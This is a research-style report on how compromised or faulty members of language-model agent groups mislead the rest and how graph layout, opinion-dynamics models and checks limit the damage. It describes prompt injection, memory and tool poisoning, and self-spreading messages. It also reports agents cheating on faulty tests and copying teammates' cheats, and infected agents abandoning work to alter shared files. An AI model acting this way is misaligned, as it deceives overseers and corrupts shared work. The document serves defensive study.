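# Defending groups of language-model agents against compromised members

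## How language-model agents work in groups and how a member is compromised

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, an AI system that replies to text with text. Developers give the model a role, a memory and often tools such as web search, and let it work through a task in many steps. Increasingly, they have several agents work on one task and exchange messages. The agents are meant to use each other's messages in their own work, so a member that sends false or harmful messages can mislead members that are working properly. An attacker may be steering that member, or it may simply be making mistakes. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many defenses. Some limit which agents can write to which others. Others find the bad member and cut it off, repair its messages, give its answers less weight, or combine all the agents' answers by a rule that tolerates a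 few false ones.

### What an agent is and why people use several

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as having four components: an underlying model, a role (standing instructions that define its job), a memory of earlier exchanges and outside knowledge, and a set of tools. Two agents may run on the same model and differ only in the other three. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of agent groups, defines a group as at least two separately addressable participants that can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. A single model that drafts, criticizes and revises its own answer is therefore not a group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) similarly excludes such a model, because all its reasoning happens in one loop.

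One reason to use a group of agents is that they can debate. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 67 percent for a single agent to about 82 percent. A majority vote without discussion reached only 69 percent, so most of the gain came from reading the other answers rather than from having more of them. The three figures were closer together on grade-school word problems, at 77 percent for a single agent, 85 percent for debate and 81 percent for a majority vote.

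Commercial developers use groups of agents for more ordinary reasons, such as dividing up work and checking it. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, describes a code review in which a lead agent assigns checks of security, test coverage and style to separate agents and merges their reports. In another pattern, one agent drafts replies to customers and a second checks each draft against the company's documentation. In a third, research agents write their findings into a common store that all of them can read at once. The guide also warns that a checking agent with no explicit criteria will approve whatever it receives.

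Groups of agents do not always outperform a single agent. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group in 260 configurations, holding tools, instructions and computing budget constant. The best group beat the single agent by 80.8 percent on financial analysis, and the worst fell 70 percent short of it on a planning task whose steps had to be done in order. Every kind of group did worse than one agent on that planning task, which suggests that for some work, using a single agent avoids the risk of a compromised member without hurting performance. Based on an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, groups without any cross-checking amplified errors 17.2 times, and groups with a checking coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The groups differed much less in the share of tasks they failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

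### The group as a graph

Most work on defenses treats the group as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as directed links. For $N$ agents, an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$ of zeros and ones records the links. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets $A_{ij}=1$ when agent $j$ sends its messages to agent $i$, so row $i$ shows which agents $i$ hears from, and column $j$ shows which agents $j$ sends messages to. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes linear groups, where each agent passes its work to the next, flat groups, where every agent writes to all the others, and hierarchical groups, where messages run down a tree from a root.

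The agents work in rounds. Let $q$ be the user's query and $R_i^{(t)}$ the response of agent $i$ in round $t$. In the first round each agent sees only $q$. After that, in the version of debate that Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write down, each agent answers from the query, its own last response and its neighbors' last responses:

$$R_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}_i\big(q,\ R_i^{(t-1)},\ \{R_j^{(t-1)} : A_{ij}=1\}\big)$$

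In G-Safeguard, the agents speak in turn instead, and each reads what its neighbors have written earlier in the same round. This matters for defense because a false claim can travel the length of a chain in one round, rather than moving one link per round as it can when all agents answer at once.

At the end an aggregation rule turns the responses into one answer:

$$a^{(t)} = \mathrm{Agg}\big(R_1^{(t)}, \dots, R_N^{(t)}\big)$$

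The rule may be a majority vote, a summary by a further agent, or the output of whichever agent speaks last, which then decides alone. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, study a variant in which a manager splits the task into subtasks and gives each one to several agents with the same role, who answer without seeing each other's work. The manager aggregates their answers, decides whether another subtask is necessary, and then combines the results. Members of such a group cannot persuade each other, so a false answer must get past the manager's aggregation rule to do harm.

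Du and colleagues print a real exchange that shows the ordinary debate cycle. The question describes a cube with a positive integer on each face. Each corner is labelled with the product of the three faces that meet there, and the corner numbers add up to 1001. The agents must choose the sum of the face numbers from 18, 13, 1001 and 31. Each of the three agents reads the other two, so $A$ has a one everywhere except on the diagonal. In round one, with no messages to read, the agents answer 18, 1001 and 31, so a vote would be a three-way tie. In round two each agent receives the other two answers with their reasoning, and all three answer 31. This is correct because the sum of the corner numbers equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces. The only way to split 1001 into three factors greater than one is 7 × 11 × 13, and those factors add up to 31.

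Two agents here replaced their own answers with a third agent's, but the update rule does not require the third agent to be right. Wynn and colleagues ran debates among three small models with no attacker present and found that when agents changed their answers, they went from correct to incorrect more often than from incorrect to correct.

### Where an adversary can stand

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions from which an attack can start. An outsider controls content or services that the group consults, such as a web page. A user attacks through the ordinary interface. A member adversary controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure adversary controls something the agents share, whether the coordinator, the message router, the memory store, or the monitoring system. A usable threat model also has to state what the attacker can alter, how many members it controls and for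 how long, and which property of the group the defender wants to protect, because position alone does not determine how dangerous an attacker is.

Published security tests most often assume that the adversary controls one or more members of the group. Wang, Chen and Gong give three ways this could happen: the group may include an agent from an untrusted supplier, one of several organizations running the group together may be hostile, or the attacker may break into the computer on which an honest agent runs. They also assume that the attacker's agents can coordinate their answers, which is prudent for anyone relying on a vote.

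A defense against an attacker in one position may do nothing against an attacker in another. *MIRROR* (2026) describes a protocol that defends against attacks on the infrastructure by sending every message over several separate routes, assuming the attacker controls fewer than half of them. The paper states that the protocol offers no protection once the sender is compromised, because the sender then puts the same false message on every route.

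### Three ways to compromise a member

An attacker can compromise an agent through its instructions, its memory or its tools. The best-known method is injecting instructions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness to what it calls instruction boundary collapse, the agent's failure to separate commands from the data it is supposed to work on. The model receives both as one stretch of text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can take effect as though the developer had written it. An injection is direct when the attacker addresses the agent and indirect when the text arrives with something the agent fetches.

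An attacker can poison an agent's memory by planting false records of past conversations, or false entries in a database that the agent consults. These shape the agent's answers later, whenever it draws on them. An attacker can also manipulate the tools the agent uses to act on the world, for purposes such as stealing data or harming the user.

An agent in a group also takes in its neighbors' messages, so text from one compromised member can act on the next as an injection. Xu and colleagues judge that defenses centered on the model itself are well established, while work on the risks of interaction among agents remains largely exploratory.

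Experiments often skip the step in which an agent is compromised. In the prompt-injection tests of G-Safeguard, Wang and colleagues assigned some agents the role of attacker and had them feed misinformation to the others. In the memory tests, they placed erroneous messages in the attacking agent's context. Such experiments can help show how a compromised member harms a group, but not how hard it is to compromise one.

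### Compromised, faulty, infected and Byzantine agents

A compromised agent is one whose output an attacker controls or steers. A faulty agent gives wrong output without malicious intent, though Huang and colleagues use "faulty" for both clumsy and malicious agents. The two can look the same from the outside, and the same error does equal damage in either case. But an attacker can choose when to introduce a falsehood and how to word it, and can have several agents agree on it. Faulty agents' errors are unplanned, although agents that run on the same model may still make the same mistake.

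An infected agent was honest at first and now repeats harmful content that it received from others. Zhou and colleagues define the infected set in round $k$ as

$$\mathcal{I}_k = \{\, i \notin V_{\mathrm{atk}} : J(R_i^{(0)}) = 1,\ J(R_i^{(k)}) = 0 \,\}$$

where $V_{\mathrm{atk}}$ is the set of agents under the attacker's direct control and $J$ is a judge that returns 0 if the attack has succeeded on a response and 1 if it has not. G-Safeguard makes no such separation and lets its set of attacked agents grow from round to round. The separation seems worth making, because infected agents go on spreading the content after a defender has silenced its source. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, treating only the original attackers left the attack more successful after three rounds than treating the infected agents too, by 11 percent for memory attacks and 30 percent for tool attacks. An infected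 agent may also recover once sound messages outweigh the false ones, so a defender can often correct it and need not remove it.

The term Byzantine comes from distributed computing and describes an agent that may deviate in any way, through fault or malice. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checkable messages between agents, takes this view. It assumes that an adversary fully controls the sender, which may be a model under injected instructions, a model that has made something up, or malicious code. The defender doesn't need to know why a member deviates, but the defense works only under stricter conditions. For instance, the classical guarantees for Byzantine agreement hold only if fewer than a third of the members deviate, so a group of seven can tolerate two such members but not three.

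The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of cases in which the attack reached its goal. Papers differ in what they count as a case. G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, defines ASR as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly. Another option is to count whole runs by their final answer. If three of eight agents end up with the attacker's answer and the other five outvote them with the correct one, the ASR is 37.5 percent per agent and zero per run. G-Safeguard's measure also includes ordinary mistakes, so the rise in ASR is a better guide to the attack's effect than the level. In its tests on a commonsense quiz, the ASR for chains of GPT-4o-mini agents rose from 29 percent in round 0 to 46 percent after three undefended rounds.

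### Why checking each agent separately is not enough

One defense is to filter the inputs and outputs of each agent with a model that screens text for harmful content, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard. These models are suited to detecting messages that are harmful in themselves. But a compromised agent in a debate may only need to send a plausible wrong answer, and a filter could only block it by checking it against the right one.

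Some failures are not present in any single message. Yang and colleagues collect cases in which a group combined harmless fragments of instructions into something harmful, and others in which individually true reports led the group to a false belief. In another case, outside text passed through honest specialist agents until it reached an agent with permission to run code or send email. Each handoff looked legitimate to the agent that received it, and the violation was visible only after tracing where the text came from and what authority it had gained as it was passed along.

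Testing agents one at a time can miss misbehavior that they pick up from teammates, even when there is no attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Only 7 percent cheated when working alone, compared with 94 percent of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

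Some failures inside a group do not depend on the agents interacting. Yang and colleagues call an effect inherited if it stays much the same when the interaction is removed. If an injection works equally well on an agent by itself, its effect is inherited, and a filter on that agent is a sensible remedy. The reason to look at the whole graph is that interaction enlarges some effects and creates others.

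### Before, during and after a run

A defender can act at three points. The first is before a run, when the designer decides which entries of $A$ are ones, which agents hold which permissions, and how the group will combine its answers. These choices require no detection, but the designer has to make them without knowing which member will be compromised.

During a run, a defense can block or rewrite a message, send it by another path, or isolate an agent. G-Safeguard, for example, examines the messages at the end of each round and removes the outgoing links of the agents it judges to be attackers. In the notation above, this sets column $j$ of $A$ to zero for every suspect $j$. Wang and colleagues concede that the attack has already taken over some members by then. Timing also matters for other interventions, because stopping a message is much easier than undoing an entry it has caused another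 agent to write into a shared memory.

After a run, or after a defense has failed, the defender repairs the group by withdrawing permissions, rolling shared memory back to an earlier state and checking that the group again behaves as it should. Removing the compromised agent is not enough, because its influence may survive in stored memories, files, credentials it passed on and new agents the group has since started. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

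## How a false claim spreads from one agent to the rest

In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published one of sociology's best-known models of how opinions spread through a group. In it, people repeatedly average their own opinion with their neighbors' but stay partly attached to their initial opinion. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to agents that discuss a multiple-choice question while one of them, under an attacker's instructions, defends a wrong answer. The model simplifies how agents interact, but it can be used to calculate, for example, how much more damage a compromised coordinator can do than a compromised worker.

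### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

An agent's opinion in round $t$ is a list of probabilities $b_i(t)$, one for each possible answer. Its prior belief $s_i$ is the opinion it forms before reading any messages. In each round it updates its opinion by the rule

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j} w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

where the sum runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. Stubbornness, $\gamma_i$, is the weight the agent keeps on its prior belief. Peer resistance, $\alpha_i$, sets how much of the remaining weight stays with its current opinion. The rest goes to its neighbors, and the trust weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to one, divide it among them.

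Suppose $\gamma_i$ is one third and $\alpha_i$ is one half. The agent's prior belief, its current opinion and its neighbors' average opinion then each get a third of the weight. If the agent started out 90 percent sure of the right answer and still is, while its neighbors are 30 percent sure of it on average, the agent becomes 70 percent sure.

Peer resistance only slows how quickly an agent changes its opinion, whereas stubbornness pulls the agent back toward its first answer in every round. Abedini and colleagues suggest that a developer could raise stubbornness by giving the agent strict instructions or tying it to a verified database, and raise peer resistance by telling it to examine each message critically before accepting it. The equation doesn't account for whether an opinion is true, so a false answer spreads in the same way as a correct one.

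### Why one stubborn agent can take over

Without an attacker, a connected group of fully agreeable agents, meaning that $\gamma_i = 0$ and $\alpha_i$ is below one, reaches a consensus. Under symmetric weights, this consensus is the plain average of their starting opinions. The attack adds an agent that never changes its answer.

Consider how far each honest agent's opinion is from the attacker's. In every round an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its own and its neighbors', so the largest distance in the group cannot grow. Agents that hear the attacker move closer to it, and agents that hear them follow. Since nobody is attached to a prior belief, nothing pulls them back, and all the distances shrink to zero. In a complete graph, where everyone reads everyone else, the calculation is simple if the honest agents start with the same opinion. With $w_a$ as the trust weight each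 of them gives to the attacker, the distance $d$ follows

$$d(t+1) = \big(1-(1-\alpha)\,w_a\big)\,d(t)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $w_a = 0.2$, the honest agents move a tenth of the remaining distance toward the attacker's answer in each round. After seven rounds, less than half of the original distance is left, so they give the attacker's answer more weight than the one they all began with.

To take over the group, the attacker only needs to be heard and to keep holding to its answer. It does not need an unusually high trust weight or a good argument. Raising $\alpha$ delays the takeover without preventing it. But if an honest member is also fully stubborn and holds to the right answer, the agreeable agents settle somewhere between the two answers.

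### What the attacker's position is worth

Real agents presumably keep some attachment to their own first answer, and the final opinion is then a mixture. Abedini and colleagues combine stubbornness and peer resistance into one number, the susceptibility

$$\psi = \frac{(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

Once the discussion has settled, an agent's opinion is a weighted average of its neighbors' opinions, with weight $\psi$, and its own prior belief, with weight $1-\psi$. The agent above, which splits its weight into equal thirds, has a susceptibility $\psi$ of one half.

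The attacker's share $r_a$ is the weight of its answer in the average final opinion of all $N$ agents, including itself. Abedini and colleagues compare the complete graph with a star, in which one hub exchanges messages with every other agent and those agents, the leaves, have no links among themselves. For a fully stubborn attacker the shares are

$$r_a^{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

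$$r_a^{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w_a (N-1)\,\psi}{N\big(1-\psi(1-w_a)\big)}$$

$$r_a^{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w_a\,\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\big(1-\psi^2(1-w_a)\big)}$$

In a group of six agents with a susceptibility of 0.5, half of each honest agent's final opinion comes from its neighbors. If an agent with five neighbors trusts them all equally, each gets a trust weight of 0.2. In a star graph, the leaves hear only the hub, so the answer of an attacker at the hub makes up half of each leaf's final opinion. An attacker at a leaf can reach the other leaves only through the hub, so its answer has a weight of 0.125 in the hub's opinion and half of that, 0.0625, in the other leaves' opinions. In a complete graph, the attacker's answer has the same weight $x$ in every honest agent's opinion. One of each honest agent's five neighbors is the attacker and the other four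 hold its answer with weight $x$, so $x = 0.5\,(0.2 + 0.8x)$, which gives one sixth.

| Attacker's position | Share of the whole group's opinion | Average weight among the five honest agents | Trust weight needed for a share above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.58 | 0.50 | any |
| Complete graph | 0.31 | 0.17 | above 0.67 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.23 | 0.075 | out of reach |

These parameters are illustrative, not measured from any real group. But Abedini and colleagues prove that the hub attacker has the largest share and the leaf attacker the smallest in any group of three or more, as long as the susceptibility and the trust weight are strictly between zero and one. If honest agents have no stubbornness, $\psi$ equals one and all three formulas give a share of one, which is the complete takeover described above.

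The trust weight does not appear in the formula for an attacker at the hub, because the leaves hear only the hub and cannot listen to another agent instead. Adding honest agents does little to help the leaves either. As a group that spreads its attention evenly grows, the attacker's share falls toward zero if the attacker is in a complete graph or at a leaf, but only to $\psi$ if it is at the hub. Lowering the trust weight reduces the attacker's share in a complete graph or at a leaf, and the defense that Abedini and colleagues propose is based on this effect.

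The share measures how far opinions move, not how many agents end up with a wrong answer, so it is not an ASR. In the hub example, honest agents that began certain of the right answer end up exactly balanced between it and the wrong one. If they were slightly more susceptible, all five would switch, and if they were slightly less so, none would. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) builds on the same formulas and treats such a group as an ensemble, a weighted mixture of its members' initial beliefs. Stubborn members get large weights whether or not they are competent.

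### How well the model fits language-model agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on groups built from six language models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to pick the right software tool from a list of names. Each agent answered alone and then took part in ten rounds of discussion, reporting its probabilities for the five options every time. The researchers fitted the equation afterwards by finding the parameters that best reproduced the reported probabilities.

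The researchers measured the fit by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than always predicting the mean. Average values ranged from 0.851 for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, to 0.982 for Gemini 3 Flash, both on ToolBench. When they fitted the equation only to data through round seven and used it to predict the last three rounds, $R^2$ was between 0.766 and 0.968.

The attack success rate (ASR) was measured only on questions that every honest agent ended up answering correctly when the group had no attacker. It is the share of honest agents, over those questions, that started with the right answer and finished with a wrong one once the attacker was present. In groups of six, it averaged 0.65 with the attacker at the hub, 0.33 in a complete graph and 0.24 with the attacker at a leaf, which is the order the formulas predict. The rate varied a great deal with the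 model and with how agreeable it was instructed to be. At the hub, the attacker misled 99 percent of GPT-OSS-120B agents on CommonsenseQA in one setting and 15 percent in another.

In one example, a leaf attacker persuaded every honest agent to choose the wrong tool. The task was to pick a tool that could send a text message, and all five honest agents at first chose the correct one, SMS_v2. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a decoy and that the right choice was petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round and the other leaves after two, and all of them kept that answer until the end.

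The high $R^2$ values do not prove that language-model agents follow a linear law, because the instructions that set the agents' character also told them how far to shift their beliefs. Highly agreeable agents were instructed to shift by 70 to 80 percent when a peer gave reasons, and the least agreeable by at most 5 percent. Some of the linearity therefore came from the prompts. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that dialogues among five identical agents largely agreed with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, except when the agents ran on Mistral Large. The same doubt applies to this result, because the prompt in the Friedkin–Johnsen runs invited agents to take their initial beliefs into account.

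Opinions often change little from one round to the next, so even a forecast of no change can score well. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) avoided this by fitting the changes between rounds instead of the opinions. For three open models that discussed medical diagnoses, the Friedkin–Johnsen model then reached an $R^2$ of only 0.30 to 0.37, and 0.04 to 0.12 on runs left out of the fitting. Each group had only three agents, arranged in a ring, and no attacker, so these results do not refute those of Abedini and colleagues, but they suggest that $R^2$ on opinion levels is a lenient test.

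With GPT-5 mini and GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker appears to have misled highly agreeable agents less often than moderately agreeable ones when it was at a leaf or in a complete graph. For GPT-5 mini on ToolBench in a complete graph, where the honest agents were also the least persuasive, the rates were 2 percent for highly agreeable agents and 28 percent for moderately agreeable ones. The formulas imply the opposite. This is probably because the instructions told highly agreeable agents to shift further when several peers agreed, so the honest majority kept its members from following the attacker. A mathematical model with fixed trust weights doesn't include this majority effect.

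The ranking of positions therefore seems to be the most dependable result. It follows from which agents receive whose messages, and it held for all six models when the researchers averaged the results over the agents' instructions.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

In the tests above, someone had instructed an agent to mislead the others. Vaid instead studied how misconduct spreads when all the agents have been instructed to behave. The 17 preregistered experiments involved about 20,000 agents and used programming problems with a faulty test. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent could only submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

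The 94 percent figure above comes from an experiment in which Vaid planted no cheater. Teams of 4 or 16 agents worked for three rounds and could open a file containing their teammates' code from the previous round, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw only honest work in the file, 4 percent cheated. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members that had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

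Agents that see a cheat may cheat more often because they are working on problems that invite cheating. Other experiments control for this by planting a cheat in the file and changing nothing else. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

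To test how cheating spreads from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, and no code carried a label. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents with none. But none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

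Unlike the stubborn attacker, the agents that spread the cheat in these experiments were not trying to persuade anyone. In this report's terms, they were infected without anyone having compromised a member. They were not deceived about the facts either, since the cheat did what it appeared to do and their instructions included the rules against it. They seem to have picked up both a working method and a sense that it was permitted. Adding a line to the file saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat still cheated.

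A defense that looks for hostile intentions could miss all of this, and so could one that marks bad work as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In teams whose file had no labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the file had already labeled the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

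Something similar has happened outside such experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a research swarm found a flaw in how mathematical proofs were graded, and others picked up its fraudulent proofs from a shared library. It is harder to tell how much exposure to an exploit influences agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm whose agents adopted exploits from a message board, but points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

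### Where a linear model should fail

Vaid's results depart from the Friedkin–Johnsen model in one respect. The model adds up neighbors' influence, so three cheating teammates should have three times the effect of one. In GPT-4.1, the first accepted cheat raised the cheating rate by 77 percentage points, and the next two together raised it by only 8.

The equation also doesn't account for the evidence in a message. The trust weight between two agents stays the same whatever the message contains, but an agent that reads a convincing argument may abandon its answer at once, as two agents did in the cube problem. The petFood case looks similar, though the argument was false. After one round the hub gave the wrong tool a probability of 80 percent, while four of its five neighbors favored the right one. The equation can reproduce that jump if the fitted trust weight is large enough, but nobody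 could have known this weight before seeing the argument. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) also found that language-model agents discussing nuclear energy shifted more sharply than agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adjusted gradually.

Agents can also arrive at opinions that nobody in the group held. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, every opinion is an average of the starting ones, so no agent can become more confident in an answer than the most confident agent was at the start. Pokharel and Dantu found that the probability agents assigned to the correct diagnosis rose more than 10 points above that limit in 77 percent of runs with Llama-3.1-70B, and in about a quarter of runs with two other models. These increases did not make Llama more accurate, and Llama was right less often than the other two models.

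The formulas may be missing the model's own leaning on the topic. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) added a constant pull toward an opinion that depends on the language model and the subject, which reduced the error in the group's predicted average opinion by up to 88 percent. An attacker's false claim would presumably spread more easily than the original formulas suggest if it agrees with that leaning, and less easily if it goes against it.

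Agents may also distort their opinions when they put them into words. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that each of four models did this in its own way. In groups of easily swayed agents, the distortion built up into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups anchored to their initial opinions kept most of it from building up. This agrees with the Friedkin–Johnsen account of why some stubbornness is protective.

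The model tracks only opinions, so it does not cover the risks of tool use. Suppose that one agent out of six believes a false claim and has permission to send money or delete files. It can do damage before the other five persuade it that the claim is false, even though the group's average opinion is close to the truth and a vote would give the right answer. The final average does not measure this risk, which is the probability that any agent with dangerous permissions acts on the claim at any point.

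The model seems least suited to instructions that tell an agent to pass them on. In the leaf example above, the attacker's influence halved between the hub and the next leaf. A self-copying message need not weaken, since every agent that accepts it becomes a new source. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested this with pairs of agents that met briefly, exchanged messages and then lost everything except their files. Some messages were still spreading after ten meetings in a chain, because each new host wrote them into its own files. If $p$ is the chance that one meeting passes the message on, the message tends to spread exponentially, like an epidemic, once each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others. A model that averages opinions cannot produce this kind of growth.

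The content often changed as it spread. After some meetings, a text about American dominance had become a note about dependence on a type of computer infrastructure, but it kept spreading. An average of opinions cannot describe this change either, and a filter that searches for the original wording could miss the later versions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran teams of six coding agents. Infected agents sometimes dropped their assigned work and altered shared files to preserve the idea. The researchers consider the danger real but limited so far. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy that three other models adopted. When the first infected agent could reach only one teammate, few of the others adopted the idea. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost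 completely immune.

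## Choosing which agents may talk to each other

A designer can limit which agents a compromised member can mislead directly by fixing the communication graph before a run. Researchers disagree about which layout is safest. A chain of agents came out worst in one well-known comparison and best in another. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies placed the compromised agent in different positions and counted different things as damage.

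### The common layouts

In a chain, each agent links only to the agents before and after it, and in some systems messages run only forward. Joining the two ends of a chain makes a cycle. A tree branches from a root over several levels. The other common layouts are the star and the complete graph, which some papers call a mesh. With six agents and two-way links, a chain has 5 links and a complete graph has 15.

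The word "hierarchical" is less precise. Huang and colleagues formally define a hierarchical group as a tree, but the systems they tested under that name mix one-way and two-way links. In one, two agents argue and a third judges the result. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) describes fixed layouts as effective but often inflexible when tasks vary, and the experiments below suggest the same is true of their safety.

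### One faulty agent in six systems

Huang and colleagues took two existing systems for each of three structures and made one agent in each system faulty. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or altered its messages directly, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines. They did not tell the other agents. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers, all scored from 0 to 100.

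| Structure | System | Number of agents | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final answer | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | MetaGPT | 5 | Code engineer | Test engineer | 23.7 |
| Linear | Self-collaboration | 3 | Coder | Tester | (both systems) |
| Flat | Camel | 2 | Assistant | User | 10.5 |
| Flat | SPP | 2 to 5 | Programmer | AI assistant | (both systems) |
| Hierarchical | MAD | 3 | Debater | Judge | 5.5 |
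| Hierarchical | AgentVerse | 4 | Solver | Critic | (both systems) |

The ranking was the same for both methods of introducing errors and for both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Those models are several generations old, so the size of the drops may not be a good guide to current systems. The paper is also inconsistent about the hierarchical figure, since its conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods.

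Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical result to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the answer from agents doing the same subtask. If so, redundancy matters at least as much as the shape of the graph. The judge in MAD hears two debaters, only one of them faulty. The test engineer in MetaGPT receives code only from the faulty engineer, so it has no second version to compare. Two of the six systems were set up only for programming, so the linear and flat results on the other three tasks come from one system each. A faulty agent lowered programming scores the most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for evaluating answers and 4.7 for translation.

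The faulty agent in these tests was always a worker. The damage was greater when the researchers instead made the agent that assigns the work faulty. MetaGPT's programming score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer, and Camel showed a similar gap. The researchers did not test a faulty judge. A hierarchy may therefore protect well against a bad worker but badly against a bad supervisor, as the formula for an attacker at the hub suggests.

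Huang and colleagues also tried two additions that keep the basic layout. The Challenger is an instruction for every agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects their errors. In the Self-collaboration system, rewriting the coder's instructions lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The Challenger raised it to 70.7, the Inspector to 74.4, and the two together to 75.0, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. When the researchers altered the coder's messages instead, the two together recovered 93 percent. Neither addition did much harm to an uncompromised group, which scored 76.8 with both.

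The Challenger probably works because the agents share a model. A tester can usually spot the coder's mistake, but its role doesn't include objecting. These results come from programming tasks in the two weaker structures, and 96.4 percent is the best case. The Inspector also handles every message in the group, so an attacker who controlled it would have at least as much influence as one at the hub of a star. The experiments did not test a compromised Inspector.

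### Why a chain can also come out best

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-4o-mini agents answer the same questions and discuss them over ten turns, while one agent argued for wrong answers. On statements of fact, the five honest agents' accuracy fell from 95.0 to 66.8 percent when the group was connected in a star, but only from 93.5 to 84.2 percent when it was connected in a chain. Yu and colleagues conclude that groups with fewer connections are safer.

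But the complete graph has the most links, and it did better than the star on all three sets of questions. The attacker's position explains the results better. The graph statistics that Yu and colleagues report imply that the attacker was at the hub of the star, the root of the tree and the far end of the chain. They also imply that the outer agents of the "star" were linked in a ring, since a plain star would have a lower efficiency score than the paper reports.

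The Friedkin–Johnsen model can predict how much influence an attacker should have in each of these positions. The third column below gives the weight of the attacker's answer in the average honest agent's final opinion, assuming a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal trust in all neighbors. The last three columns give the measured fall in the honest agents' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Layout | Attacker's position | Predicted weight | Facts | Common sense | Mathematics |
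|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 0.07 | 9.3 | −0.5 (a gain) | 2.8 |
| Cycle | Any | 0.15 | 15.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Tree | Root | 0.17 | 18.8 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Complete graph | Any | 0.17 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Star with outer ring | Hub | 0.25 | 28.2 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
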